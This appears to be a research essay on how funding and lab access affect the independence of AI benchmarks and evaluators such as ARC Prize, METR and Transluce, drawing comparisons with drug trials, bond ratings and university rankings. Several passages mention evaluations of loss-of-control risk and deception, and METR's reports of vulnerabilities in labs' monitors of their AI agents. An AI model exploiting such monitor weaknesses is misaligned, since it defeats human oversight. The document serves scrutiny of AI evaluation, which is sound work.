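ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test the labs' leading models. It requires every model provider to agree to keep no data from the test, but admits that some leakage is possible over time because the tasks are still sent to outside computers. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking. The fully private set is for the foundation's competition, and very few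 people have access to it.

Outsiders can't inspect the secret tasks, so ARC Prize had people try them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks in the original version and together solved them all. In ARC-AGI-2, each task was solved by at least two members of the public. These trials show that people can solve the hidden tasks, an assurance that FrontierMath's early users didn't have.

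Independent developers can submit open-source systems for verification. The foundation audits the code to make sure it doesn't record the tasks or send them to unknown services, then runs it. On ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within three percentage points of each other. That seems too strict. If a system has an even chance of solving each task, the standard error of the gap between two sets of 120 tasks is about 6.5 points, so even without cheating it would pass only about a third of the time. Closely matched tasks would reduce the noise, and systems with very low scores would pass more often. But a result outside the limit would be weak evidence of cheating. The other versions have wider limits of ten points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

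ARC Prize chooses which commercial models to test and requires the company's model service to earn more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with enough customers to earn that much has to build models that work well generally. This may be true, but the rule also favours established companies, much as unlimited private testing does on Arena.

ARC Prize publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors can't extend the deadline. If a lab abandons the model, the deadline never arrives, so a bad result could stay private. ARC Prize tells labs not to use its tests as a development tool. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about it. An academic panel reviews the methods but doesn't check individual results.

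Keeping questions secret doesn't settle disputes about the settings used to run a test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. OpenAI's preferred settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's policy now allows results from a minimal harness that is the same for every company and results that use features the provider designed, and it labels and reports the two separately. This looks like a response to OpenAI, and it is sensible because readers can see how much a company's own tools add.

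ARC Prize funds its tests with donations from individuals, foundations and labs, and accepts free model use from the labs it tests. It discloses this support. It reimburses independent developers up to $2,500 for a verified high score and limits the cost of any single run on the semi-private set to $10,000. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that testing o3's preview cost $200 per task on its cheaper setting and $20,000 per task on its more expensive one. At those prices, $10,000 would have covered 50 tasks on the cheaper setting and less than one on the more expensive setting.

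The cap also keeps a lab from buying its model more computing than the foundation could afford for a competitor's. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a semi-private score of 62.7% in September 2026 at a cost of $26,000, which is over the cap. The foundation calculates costs at retail prices, so free or discounted use might explain the excess, but its policy mentions no such exception. If OpenAI's credits covered the run, OpenAI helped pay for the test of its own model. ARC Prize's rules permit that if it discloses the credits, but readers would also need to know whether other labs' models could have had the same budget.

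## Donors, governments and the need for company access

Benchmark builders that take no funding from labs usually get their money from foundations, rich individuals or governments. For some kinds of testing, they also need the labs to give them access. Most of the evidence on both points comes from safety evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, because several of them publish who funds them and how they work with labs.

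### Who pays for the evaluations that labs cite

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal to the labs. About 166 came from outside the labs, a little over two per system card.

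The same outside evaluators appear in different labs' cards, and some of them receive money from labs they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. For example, suppose 20 evaluators each had three funders drawn at random from a pool of 60. Each funder would support one evaluator on average, so if a single funder supported 12, that would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

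This is unsurprising, since few foundations pay for such work, and it doesn't show that any funder influenced a finding. But it does affect how much weight readers should give to agreement between evaluators. When three evaluators reach the same verdict, readers have something close to three independent opinions if the funders are separate, but the agreement is weaker evidence if a shared funder's priorities shaped what all three study.

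The evaluators' own lists show some of the overlap. Schmidt Sciences, which paid for the pilot of Epoch AI's Open Problems benchmark, also supports METR, a nonprofit evaluator that takes no payment from labs. The EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has contracts with both Epoch AI and METR. Epoch AI also lists METR as a client, which it helped to build a software engineering benchmark in 2025.

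*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* can map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it will miss private arrangements. Labs can also leave tests out of their system cards. The 68% figure counts evaluations without weighting them by effort, so months of work by an outside team could count the same as a multiple-choice test that a lab ran overnight.

### Donations from foundations and lab employees

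METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Nearly all its income comes from donations, and its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, nearly 80 times the $900,000 it would cost to build the illustrative 300-question benchmark. So donors can pay for expensive independent testing, at least when it concerns a risk they worry about. They might give much less to a university group with a medical benchmark.

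In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from individual lab employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

The new rule is much stricter, but it may leave a gap. METR also receives money from Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which run funds that pool many people's donations. A lab employee who gave to one of these funds might support METR without directing the money there, and METR's published rule doesn't address that case.

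Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, made a different choice. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, unrestricted donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. It received nothing from the companies themselves. As of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

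The combined 38% would have been under METR's old ceiling. It is probably less dangerous than the same amount from a company, which could threaten to stop paying after a bad report. Employees decide separately, and someone who funds an outside evaluator may well want it to be tough on their employer. But Transluce says the money came from the employees' "personal holdings". At a fast-growing lab those presumably include company shares, so the donors could lose money if a damaging finding reduced the lab's value. It would also help to know how many donors there were, because one person giving 32% of the revenue would have far more influence than a hundred giving a third of a percent each.

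The donations could also bias Transluce against a lab. It received more than five times as much from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's, so OpenAI might reasonably worry about how Transluce would compare the two labs. Transluce promises that when it publishes findings about a lab's model, it will disclose funding from that lab's immediate competitors and their employees, which few disclosure rules in this field require.

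Transluce counts donors as lab employees only if they worked at the lab when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding and donated a month later would not be counted in the 32%, though their financial interest would be the same. METR's rule, as worded, also mentions employees but not former employees.

### Ties between donors, labs and evaluators

Critics of these arrangements argue that an intermediary nonprofit does not separate the evaluator from the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that had called on labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The paper describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up the evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators.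 Page Hedley, for example, was an adviser at OpenAI and then a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, and now runs an organisation called Guidelight.

Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that funded the inspectors of oil companies. The comparison illustrates the problem of public trust well, because most people would be suspicious even without proof of interference. It is less useful for judging whether the evaluations are wrong. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build a map of the connections and invites corrections, so any particular link is worth checking before relying on it.

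*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) describes links between METR's funding and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, the foundation that recommended the FrontierMath baseline grant under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded the research centre from which METR later split off. According to the essay, the foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. SE Gyges accepts that METR seems to have mostly cut its tie to the foundation, but thinks some of the foundation's money still reaches METR through others.

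A donor's stake in an AI lab is a more serious conflict if the donor still owns the shares, because they get richer if the lab does well. If they have given the shares irrevocably to a charity, a higher price gives the charity more to spend but doesn't enrich the donor. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to make this point and replies that the structure still affects public trust. That is true, but ownership still changes the size of the conflict, so foundations that fund evaluators could help by publishing their current holdings in AI companies.

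*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that personal ties also worry some White House officials and AI executives, who consider the existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the top labs. METR had investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

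In a passage that SE Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Defenders reply that AI research has always been a small community and that people from frontier labs are well suited to testing frontier models. They are right that the expertise is scarce. An evaluator that hired nobody with lab experience would be more independent, but it would probably miss things. Shares in a former employer are easier to deal with than friendships there, because the evaluator can require staff to sell the shares or stay out of that company's evaluations.

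METR has also tried to limit expectations, writing in an earlier clarification that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. SE Gyges mainly criticizes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but also blames METR for not correcting the comparison.

Critics in Washington have also singled out evaluators for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Many of its donors fear an AI catastrophe and might welcome alarming results, while donors with shares in a lab might prefer reassuring ones. Nobody has shown that either group has influenced a published finding, but it would be a mistake to assume that the two pressures cancel out.

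### Why an evaluator needs the labs anyway

Even an evaluator with ideal donors may depend on labs for access. Like a benchmark builder, it needs a lab's cooperation to test an unreleased model. It also needs access inside the company to learn whether the lab's safeguards work in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations so far have not included access to labs' live internal systems.

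METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three reports without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR sometimes tests models after release without involving their developers, but the list shows that its work on the leading American models has depended closely on the companies that make them.

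Labs decide which outside evaluators can test early versions of their models. OpenAI has invited outside groups to do so since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it coordinated external assessments of several risks, including deception and offensive hacking. The outside teams used their own methods, which gave them considerable scientific freedom, but evaluators who weren't invited could not test an early version.

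SE Gyges also objects to METR's free tokens, arguing that tokens are the main thing labs sell, so refusing cash while accepting millions of dollars' worth of tokens is not independence. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but puts no dollar value on them. They are in-kind support, and METR should publish an estimate of their value. But METR can't use them to pay salaries, and it could replace at least some of them with donations, which it can't do with early access.

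In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes a pilot assessment of several companies, METR was unusually frank in saying that its need for strong working relationships with them influenced both the design of the process and smaller decisions. It offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without an announcement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions that companies requested. Sometimes it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

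METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these decisions is easy to defend, since careful researchers leave out weak claims about anyone. But METR mentions the omissions while explaining the effect of its relationships with companies, so it evidently thinks those relationships played a part. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A benchmark builder could hardly avoid such comparisons, because even if it needs early access from five labs, it has to publish a table that ranks four of them below the top.

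### METR's autumn at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows that a lab can give evaluators better access and still withhold some information. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing and staff numbers. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

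During that period Anthropic also announced a closer arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company had brought six METR employees into its offices and given them equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points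 out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Because that range is so wide, readers would want to see what else persuaded METR. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose the fact of the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

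Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is believable, since competitors would want evidence about what makes AI research faster. People who worry about the speed of AI progress, as METR does, might not want it published either. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain about it. So another expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different estimate, and the public has no way to check, which is also a problem with secret benchmark questions.

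Access also let METR show the public that Anthropic was less certain in private than in its published report about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report, released in August, said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version that METR was allowed to read gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator limited to the public report could not have found this difference, and Anthropic evidently chose not to redact it.

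METR has also openly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR has also reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

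An evaluator that was afraid of losing access would probably not have published these criticisms, so they are better evidence of independence than any statement about funding. But they don't show what METR left out, and in the pilot it acknowledged holding some things back. Anthropic also had good reasons to tolerate criticism in 2026, when it wanted people to believe in outside evaluation. It might be less tolerant if a report threatened a major release.

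OpenAI reserved similar rights when it announced its own programme in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the four outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor can refuse a delay, though one that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, because the assessor never sees evidence on topics outside it, and readers see no redaction or other sign that anything is missing.

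### Governments as funders and testers

Public money could in principle free an evaluator from relying on donors or labs. A government can build evaluations itself, work with contractors or fund outside groups through grants. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the University of Oxford, compares these approaches with leaving the work to AI companies. Only a few agencies do much of this testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as examples.

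The two governments started with very different sums. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American body in 2024, about a seventh of what METR's donors committed in six months of 2026. The comparison is rough, because the American figure is a yearly budget and the donors' commitments may last several years, but a government agency isn't always richer than a nonprofit.

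It is not always more stable, either. Both bodies began as AI safety institutes, and both governments removed the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI was about to get a new director. New leaders may have good reasons to change what an agency tests, but a benchmark is most useful when it is run the same way for years. An agency whose priorities change with elections may struggle to do that.

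Governments also want certain results. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found that DeepSeek's performed worse and were less secure. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well have been correct, but Lutnick's department both oversees CAISI and promotes American technology, a conflict of interest much like a lab's when it tests a competitor's model.

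A government may also be a lab's customer. On the day it renamed its institute in February 2025, Britain also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The EU AI Office has different interests. It supervises the labs and needs methods that would survive a legal challenge, which makes it a fairly good client for an evaluator. Its contract with METR provides only a small part of METR's income, so losing it would do METR little harm.

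Public funding doesn't guarantee access either. Curi describes the American system as voluntary and reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself. An agency under that system has little leverage over a lab that refuses to cooperate. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' current transparency efforts were good but depended on "their goodwill".

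A law can make outside scrutiny compulsory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they are complying with its rules. A lab covered by the law can't refuse all auditors, but it still chooses which one to hire.

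## What sponsorship has done to results in other fields

Nobody seems to have compared a large set of lab-funded benchmarks with ones that labs didn't fund, so to judge how far a sponsor's money can distort results, we have to look at fields with a longer record. Medicine has the longest, and there are useful studies of bond ratings and university rankings too.

### Drug and device trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Of those trials, 68% had industry funding and 47% involved industry analysts.

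In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues combined the evidence on what this does to results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000. The main measure was a risk ratio:

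**Risk ratio = share of company-sponsored studies that favour the product ÷ share of other studies that favour it**

Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), which would mean 67 of every 100, compared with the same 50.

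In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It shows how often sponsors' products did well but not by how much, because the 19 papers that reported the size of the effect did so in ways that Lundh and colleagues could not combine. They had only four papers on side effects, and the confidence interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to be much use.

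Some of the slant is in the wording of conclusions. The conclusions of company-sponsored studies were less likely than those of other studies to agree with the results (risk ratio 0.83). Cochrane also reviewed 10 studies of people who summarise trials and found that those with financial conflicts were about twice as likely to reach conclusions that favoured the treatment, though two of the studies found no evidence of a difference in the results themselves.

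Lundh and colleagues found no sign that companies run careless trials. Medical reviewers have a standard checklist for risk of bias, which covers whether a trial assigned patients at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers left out outcomes they had measured. Company trials did about as well as others on all of these, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment.

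The checklist covers whether researchers carried out a published trial properly. A company can pass every item and still gain an advantage by comparing its drug with a weak treatment, or by publishing only the trials with favorable results.

Lundh told ScienceNordic that a company can test its new drug against a weak opponent, such as an older drug that doctors no longer use as the standard treatment, or a rival at too low a dose. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or the same drug at a different dose. A later study, *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, looked at 157 trials that three leading journals published between 2018 and 2020. The industry-funded trials had positive findings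 more often, and more of them used a placebo or no comparison treatment.

A placebo can be a legitimate comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing new antidepressants against both a placebo and the current standard treatment. But a doctor choosing between two drugs learns little from a trial that compared one of them only with a placebo.

The clearest evidence on unpublished trials also comes from antidepressants. Companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use for FDA approval, so researchers can find results that never reached a journal. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 antidepressant trials. The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials appeared in journals, but only 25 of the others did. Ten of those 25 looked positive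 in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Someone who read every article would have seen 77 trials, of which 62 (81%) were apparently positive, while the FDA considered only 50% of the full set positive.

*Reporting bias in medical research* describes an earlier analysis of 74 of these trials by Turner and colleagues, who found that the drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the published trials.

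### The same drugs with different sponsors

Companies also have an innocent reason to get better results, since they prefer to fund drugs they expect to work. *Randomised trials in context* cites a comparison by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 registered trials, in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, against 50% of government-sponsored ones. Part of that gap may reflect which drugs each sponsor picked.

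Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same pair of drugs. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Oostrom applied the same method to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in its trial, when its manufacturer or marketer was involved. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to come first, against an average likelihood of 39%. "Involved" includes some weak ties, such as an author who had declared a conflict of interest, but excluding those reduced the effect only a little.

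Observable differences between the trials, such as doses, length, and patients' age and severity of illness, explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the true share could be as high as 45%. Unpublished trials seem to matter much more. Oostrom calculated that they could explain between half and 90% of the effect, depending on how many trials went unpublished. These are rough estimates that rest on strong assumptions about the unpublished trials.

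This method holds the comparison drug fixed, so it leaves out any advantage from choosing a weak one. Oostrom found that sponsors do choose weaker comparison drugs, so this choice and selective publication probably both contribute to the gap that Lundh and colleagues measured.

The sponsorship effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Registration may not explain the whole decline, because reporting rules and attitudes to openness also changed over the same years.

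Doctors' judgment may also contribute to sponsorship bias. Psychiatric trials depend on scores that a doctor or psychologist gives after observing a patient. Research described in ProMarket found a larger sponsorship bias for drugs with distinctive side effects, which help doctors guess which drug a patient is taking. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that blinding can fail even in a properly designed trial.

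### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

For four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain this, because it should have affected Moody's ratings too.

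The researchers' summary, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011), puts the average rise in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered a borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the borrower about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is the best reason to think the fees caused the rise.

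But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, because S&P might have been too strict when investors paid. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with those of Moody's, which was already charging issuers, so they couldn't tell which agency was more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, and reinterprets the higher ratings as more informative.

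More recent evidence also complicates the case against issuer payment, because it shows that the quality of a rating depends on more than who pays for it. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

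### Shopping for a rating

Rating agencies have long said that they would not risk their reputations to please a client. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) built a mathematical model to work out when that claim is true.

In the model, an agency studies an investment and receives a signal that it is good or bad. The signal is right more often than not. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the agency's motives, while others trust the ratings without question. If an investment with a good rating defaults, the agency loses some of its reputation, which costs it future income.

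An issuer will pay for a good rating but not for a bad one. An agency that has received a bad signal is therefore tempted to give a good rating when

**fee > chance that the signal is right × chance that a bad investment defaults × value of the agency's reputation**

As an illustration, suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 25% chance of defaulting, and the agency's reputation is worth $10 million. The expected cost of a false rating is $2 million, so a $1 million fee won't tempt the agency. In a boom, when a bad investment might have only a 5% chance of defaulting, the expected cost falls to $400,000 and the same fee is enough to tempt it. Inflated ratings are also more likely when a larger share of investors are trusting, because those investors will pay more for a bond with a good rating.

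Competition among rating agencies can make things worse, even if the agencies are honest, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to another. If each agency is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of getting a good rating from one agency. With a second agency that makes independent mistakes, the chance of at least one good rating rises to 36%. The issuer publishes that rating, and investors never see the other. Private testing on Arena lets labs benefit from luck in much the same way.

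In the 2010 version of their paper, Bolton and colleagues also conclude that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for a client that brings it a lot of business. They cite He, Qian and Strahan, who found that large issuers of complex securities got more favourable ratings. The market for those securities was very concentrated. In a sample of deals based on risky American mortgages, 12 firms arranged 80% of the business.

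The model helps explain how standards could slip at rating agencies with a lot of reputation to lose. In April 2007, shortly before many top-rated mortgage securities collapsed, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Moody's profits had tripled between 2002 and 2006. The model doesn't prove that fees caused those failures, and the agencies also had poor data on how severe a housing downturn could be.

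Bolton and colleagues argue that issuers should pay rating agencies before learning their rating, and that agencies should have to publish every rating they produce. Paying in advance removes an agency's reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop an issuer from hiding the ones it dislikes, so both rules are necessary in their model. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy, and recommend oversight of its methods.

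### University rankings

QS, a company that publishes a well-known world ranking of universities, also sells consulting, advertising and data to the universities it ranks. Rankers don't normally disclose these contracts, but Russian universities have to publish their large purchases. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, used those records to see whether QS's customers did better in its ranking.

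Inside Higher Ed reports that Chirikov studied the 28 Russian universities in QS's main ranking, 22 of which had together spent nearly $2.9 million on QS-related services over eight years. Between 2016 and 2021, universities with at least five contracts rose by an average of 191 places in the QS ranking, and the others by 74.

The frequent clients might have improved more than the other universities. To check, Chirikov looked at the same universities in the ranking by Times Higher Education, which uses similar measures and had few contracts with Russian universities. The two groups' progress did not differ significantly in that ranking. Allowing for that comparison, Chirikov estimated that frequent contracts raised a university about 140 places in the QS ranking. The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few universities, with a confidence interval of roughly 15 to 265 places.

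Part of the rise came from the ratio of teaching staff to students, which made up 20% of the QS score. Frequent clients' scores on this measure improved by about 14 points, while the figures they reported to the Russian government showed no matching improvement. This part of the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Universities supply these numbers themselves, and there are several ways to count staff. Chirikov thinks QS may have been more willing to accept generous counts from frequent clients, probably without meaning to favour them.

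QS's clients may instead have learned from the advice it sells how to present their data to suit its formula, and the study can't rule this out. That would raise their QS scores without changing their Times Higher Education scores, even if QS's staff treated everyone equally. A student who used the ranking as a guide to teaching would be misled in either case, but separating the consultants from the ranking team would fix only favouritism.

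QS replied that its consulting contracts state that the work has "no direct relation to inclusion or improvement in any international rankings", and that its staff must follow a conflict of interest policy. In *"Reconsider use of global rankings with conflicts of interest", sector told* (The PIE News, 2021), QS also said that its rankings team was "functionally independent". Neither statement explains why frequent clients rose faster in one ranking than in the other. The same article mentions a study in which Julien Jacqmin found that universities that advertised with Times Higher Education rose in its ranking, though they might have improved and advertised at the same time. Times Higher Education said that it keeps its commercial products separate and that PwC audited its rankings from 2016 to 2019.

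The median contract was worth little more than $12,000, far less than a lab could pay. If QS did favour its clients, a steady relationship may have mattered more than the size of any one payment.

### How well the comparisons fit AI benchmarks

The table separates benchmarks with public questions and automatic scoring, which have little in common with drug trials, from those with secret questions or human judges, which resemble drug trials more.

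| Test | Who or what decides the result | Who can repeat it | Main customers | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric drug trial | Doctors who score patients | Anyone who can pay for a new trial | The drug's maker | Slowly, through later trials or regulators' files |
| Credit rating | Analysts, with the help of models | Another agency | Bond issuers, a few of them very large | Often only when a bond defaults |
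| QS ranking | A formula, using surveys and universities' own figures | Nobody without QS's data | Universities | Possibly never |
| Public benchmark with automatic scoring | A program | Anyone, once the model is public | A few labs | Within days or weeks if somebody reruns it |
| Benchmark with secret questions or human judges | A program or people | Usually only the builder | A few labs | After months or years |

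Automatic scoring removes one source of bias, because a program that compares answers with a fixed key gives the same marks whoever paid for the test. The findings about doctors' judgment and QS's discretion therefore apply to marking only when people do it. First Proof hid the names of the AI systems from its referees, which helps, but a model's writing style might reveal its maker, just as side effects can reveal a drug.

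A program also can't correct an unfair comparison. In a release announcement, the lab decides which competitors to include, which settings to run them on and which benchmarks to show. Running a competitor's model at low reasoning effort would be much like testing a new drug against too small a dose of an old one. The medical evidence on weak comparators therefore applies well to labs' own announcements, but less to a leaderboard that runs every model on the same tasks under the same conditions.

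When competing labs each pay for their own tests, their results can be skewed in opposite directions, which widens the gap between them and makes the labs' announcements harder to compare. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 83% using only differences among industry-funded trials, and 39% for pairs of drugs that had at least one trial with no company sponsor.

Of these findings, selective publication applies best to AI, where it may be an even bigger problem. A late-stage drug trial costs an average of $35 million, according to Oostrom, so a company can't easily run 50 and publish one. Running an AI agent through eight benchmarks costs around $800, so labs can afford many attempts, and no regulator keeps a list of them like the FDA's list of antidepressant trials.

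Low costs also make it easier for outsiders to check results. Few people could pay to repeat a drug trial just to check it, but a university can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, and competing labs have a strong incentive to. Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath score for o3 within days of the model's release. A false score on a public test probably wouldn't last long, but keeping the questions secret removes much of this protection.

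The bond market's experience is a fairly direct warning about relying on a few buyers. Some benchmark companies depend on a handful of labs, and Epoch AI's Open Problems verifiers have had only one buyer. The model's prediction about important clients should apply to them at least as strongly as it did to the rating agencies. Arena has a similar incentive because it sells evaluations to labs that it ranks. But a benchmark also ranks the sponsor's competitors, who have the motive and the staff to look for favouritism towards one lab, though not for rules that help all the large labs.

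Rating shopping is only partly possible with AI benchmarks. A rating agency usually published a rating only if the issuer wanted it, but an independent evaluator can test any public model and publish a bad score without the lab's permission. Labs can still shop for favorable scores before release, when they control access to the model, and can choose which scores to advertise afterwards.

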